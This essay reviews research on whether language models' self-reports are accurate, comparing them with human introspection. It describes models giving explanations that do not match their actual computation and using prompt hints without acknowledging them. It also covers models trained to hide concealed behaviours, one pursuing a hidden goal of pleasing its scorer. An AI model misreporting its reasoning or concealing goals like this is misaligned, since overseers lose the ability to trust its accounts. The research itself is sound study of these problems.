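Orthonormal suggests that introspection exists partly to make patterns far from the senses more consistent with one another, which points to a further difference between people and models. Suppose someone believes they are generous but resents every request for help. The belief and the resentment could coexist for years if they never came to mind together. Thinking about both at once exposes the conflict, and one of them may change.

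A language model with fixed weights can't change itself this way while it answers. It can write about a conflict between two of its tendencies and use that text for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Orthonormal accepted that a model's patterns might become more coherent during training, but expected the result to be quite different from a person who has done a lot of introspection.

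The argument for this hypothesis was that it matches how introspection feels and how focused introspection affects people's behaviour. Even if it is right, greater coherence need not make self-reports more accurate. The person in the example could resolve the conflict by deciding that all those requests were unreasonable, and keep the flattering belief.

### Ruthenis's objections

Thane Ruthenis wasn't sure that people should trust models' self-reports, but he thought these arguments against trusting them were weak. He pointed out that accurate introspection helps a mind manage its own thinking and combine what it learns in different lines of thought, so strong optimization should favour it. He also saw no reason why a brain's slack, which he expected to be mostly noise, would make introspection accurate.

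Orthonormal replied that if tighter optimization produced more coherent minds, the transcripts should show a stronger sense of self than people have, and so far they didn't. This is an impression from reading transcripts, and it doesn't address the point about noise. Slack might put people under less pressure to please when they introspect, but that alone wouldn't make their introspection accurate. People also learn from approval and disapproval of what they say about themselves, and that feedback comes soon after they speak.

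The point about usefulness is also incomplete, because a model could use accurate information about its own state without putting it into words. For example, it might keep track of how uncertain it is and still give confident answers because graders preferred them.

Ruthenis's remaining objection was that a false self-image can become true. If a model constantly uses its self-image to decide what to do, and acts on those decisions, the self-image becomes accurate. He thought the same was true of people. Orthonormal agreed that this could happen but not that it always would, because being one way and reporting another is sometimes advantageous.

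A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a model's caution is a number s, its report of its caution is s + r, and its behaviour is s + d. At the start, s is 0.2 and both r and d are 0, so the report is accurate. Training then scores only the report and pushes it to 1. Since s and r affect the report equally, gradient descent raises each by 0.4.

| | Reported caution | Actual caution |
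|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After training, if behaviour depends on s + d | 1 | 0.6 |
| After training, if behaviour copies the report | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, training the report has made the model more cautious, as Ruthenis would expect. It has also turned an accurate report into an exaggerated one.

### How a model explains a sum

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of the internal steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for simple tasks, including adding 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works in parallel and uses the 6 and the 9 to find that the last digit is 5. If the estimate is in the nineties, only 95 fits both. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

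Training can explain the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic by getting answers right. Neither task required the explanation to match the calculation.

This strongly supports the weaker claim, because people can usually report the steps of their mental arithmetic. If a child describes carrying the 1, a listener can reasonably infer that the child did carry it, but the same inference fails for the model. The result doesn't depend on unoptimized structure in the brain, though. It would be the same if people learned by backpropagation, as long as they still learned to calculate and to explain in the way they do now.

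### Predicting its own answers

A self-report can be accurate without coming from introspection. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own mental states that is unavailable to other people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that people know they are hungry without having to watch their own behavior.

Earlier work had found an apparent case of introspection, in which a language model wrote a sentence and could then identify its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gave the same prompts and sentences to other models and asked them to judge the writer's temperature. The writer had no advantage from inside information, because any model could find the clues in the text.

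Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, built the comparison with an outsider into their training. They asked models to predict features of hypothetical replies, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number, and then checked the predictions against the model's actual replies. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Training used about 30,000 examples from six sets of questions, and testing used six other sets.

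| Model | Correct self-predictions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, even though it had seen no examples of correct predictions about that behaviour.

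Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, computing its answer internally and then reporting the relevant property of that answer. Its predictions would then track changes in its behaviour automatically, because the same weights produce both. Self-simulation might also explain why the models failed on questions about long replies, such as stories.

Others doubt that this shows privileged access. Lindsey describes a study which found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would suggest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. It cites a test in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

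The low scores before training count against the idea that optimization produces accurate self-knowledge because such knowledge is useful. Extensive ordinary training had not produced this skill in these models, but a small amount of training that scored the skill directly improved it. However, predicting the second character of an imaginary reply is not very useful, so Ruthenis could still be right about kinds of self-knowledge that help a model do its work.

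### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey tested self-reports by planting a concept in a model's internal activity. To obtain a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the activity just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the pattern to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept. The model therefore couldn't succeed by noticing that it kept writing about bread.

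Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, detected injected thoughts in about 20% of trials with the best settings. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Injecting concepts also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

Only a small part of these reports was accurate. Opus 4.1 sometimes added that a planted concept felt unusually intense or stood out unnaturally, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made up such details. In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into a model's earlier reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. If he had also planted the matching concept in the model's activity before that reply, they more often accepted the word as intended, and Opus 4.1 invented a reason for thinking of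 it.

Two later papers narrow the interpretation. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could often detect that something was wrong but couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to name common, concrete things instead of the planted concept.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether models detect that a concept has been planted in their activity or just that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the experimenters offered manipulation of the prompt as a third possible answer, neither model could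 reliably tell it from manipulation of its activity.

Singh and colleagues argue that a simple detector of unusual activity would produce the same reports as a mechanism that represents the model's own states. Comparing these reports to a person noticing a stray thought therefore assumes much more than the experiments show. The researchers don't conclude from this that models can't introspect.

### How scoring changes the report

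*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced when the ability to detect injected thoughts appears in training. Before any training to act as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested copies of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at each stage of training. The first copy that could distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one came after *preference training*, which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one.

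They then trained an earlier copy of OLMo in several ways. The table shows how much more often each version reported an injected thought when there was one than when there wasn't.

| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected answers, in pairs | +14.4 |
| The same pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preferred answers only, as examples to imitate | −13.5 |
| The same pairs, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

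The effect didn't depend on any one subject area. Pairs from any single area produced some ability to tell the trials apart, and leaving out any one area didn't remove that ability.

Training also hid some of this ability. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed Gemma's pattern of activity associated with refusing requests. Correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also found a circuit in which some components respond to the planted pattern and switch off later components that otherwise produce the answer "no".

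These results support the weaker claim's point about scoring, since the same planted concept leads to different reports depending on which answers training favoured. They give less support to the idea that this pressure reshapes everything upstream, because training to refuse suppressed many correct reports but left the information behind them in place. Removing one pattern of activity brought those reports back.

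### Training models to report what they learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models accurate self-reports to learn from. They finetuned hundreds of copies of a language model, giving each a chosen behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any copy, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. Because the researchers had chosen the behaviours, they could score the descriptions for accuracy.

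The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had trained differently. On a benchmark of 56 models with concerning behaviours, all trained not to confess, it got correct descriptions from 50 of them. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method.

The adapter did less well with a model that had 52 trained behaviours, all serving a hidden goal of pleasing the system that scored its answers. It revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the goal. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models with no special behaviour, it often described behaviours from its own training examples, so its reports are leads that need checking.

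Even a very small adapter partly worked, which Shenoy and colleagues take as a sign that the models already contained the information and lacked only a way to express it. In one test, they built the adapter from a model that already had a hidden behaviour, without training it to report that behaviour. The model's rate of correct reports rose from zero to 8–10%.

If training that rewards denial can hide a behaviour and training that rewards accuracy can bring it back, thorough optimization doesn't in itself make self-reports unreliable. Their reliability depends on what training rewards and whether whoever scores them knows the right answer. This is compatible with the weaker claim, but it makes the comparison between backpropagation and the brain's learning less important.

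### How well people know their own reasons

The fifth premise compares models with people, so it matters how good human self-reports are. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour without observing what caused it. In one experiment, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, but gave reasons such as quality and didn't mention position. In their paper's abstract, which *The limits of introspection* quotes, Nisbett and Wilson attribute such reports to people's existing theories about cause and effect.

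Language models make a similar mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the right answer into a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Someone who knew Nisbett and Wilson's work would have expected something like this, so on this point human psychology is a good guide to models.

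More recent work suggests that people know some of their reasons well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for estimating the weights accurately.

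| Choices | Correlation for people's own reports | For paid observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

A second study of homes gave a correlation of 0.86, while experts on decision-making had predicted 0.44 on average. Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. They had instructions to pay attention to how they chose, which people seldom do in everyday life.

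In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of the 471 participants correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their choices. Guessing among the nine attributes would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices, so the estimates of what mattered to them may have been poor.

Language models can report how they weigh options, much as the participants in Morris and colleagues' studies did. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights for their attributes. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing its choices. Singh and colleagues note that these reports may come from the model's stored knowledge about itself and not from observing each decision as it happens. The human results leave a similar question open, since people can outperform an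 observer without the results showing how they do so.

People and models can both report some influences on their choices and invent others. Studies of the two have used different tasks, so they can't show which is more reliable overall. They show that reliability depends on what is being reported, and that people and models don't always fail on the same things. The clearest example is mental arithmetic, where people can usually describe how they added two numbers but Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't.

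### Accuracy and experience

The accuracy of a self-report does not show whether there is any experience behind it. A phone can report its battery level correctly without feeling anything, and a person in real pain can be wrong about its cause.

Whether a system introspects is easy to confuse with whether it is conscious, because introspection in people is usually conscious. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* notes that evidence of robust introspection in a new kind of system may make people more inclined to think it is conscious and to rely on what it says it feels. But the paper adds that similar self-monitoring might occur without consciousness.

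Lindsey says his results might be evidence of *access consciousness*, which means that information is available for reasoning and report, but don't directly address *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience. Experimenters who plant "bread" in a model can check its report against what they planted, but nobody has a comparable way to plant a feeling and check that it is there.

Scoring is an even bigger problem for reports about experience, because graders can't check them at all. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also trained models on pairs of answers that favoured affirming thoughts and internal states over denying them, and the models then detected more planted concepts. The better detection could be measured, but the training had rewarded the affirmations themselves, so they are no better evidence of experience than the denials they replaced.
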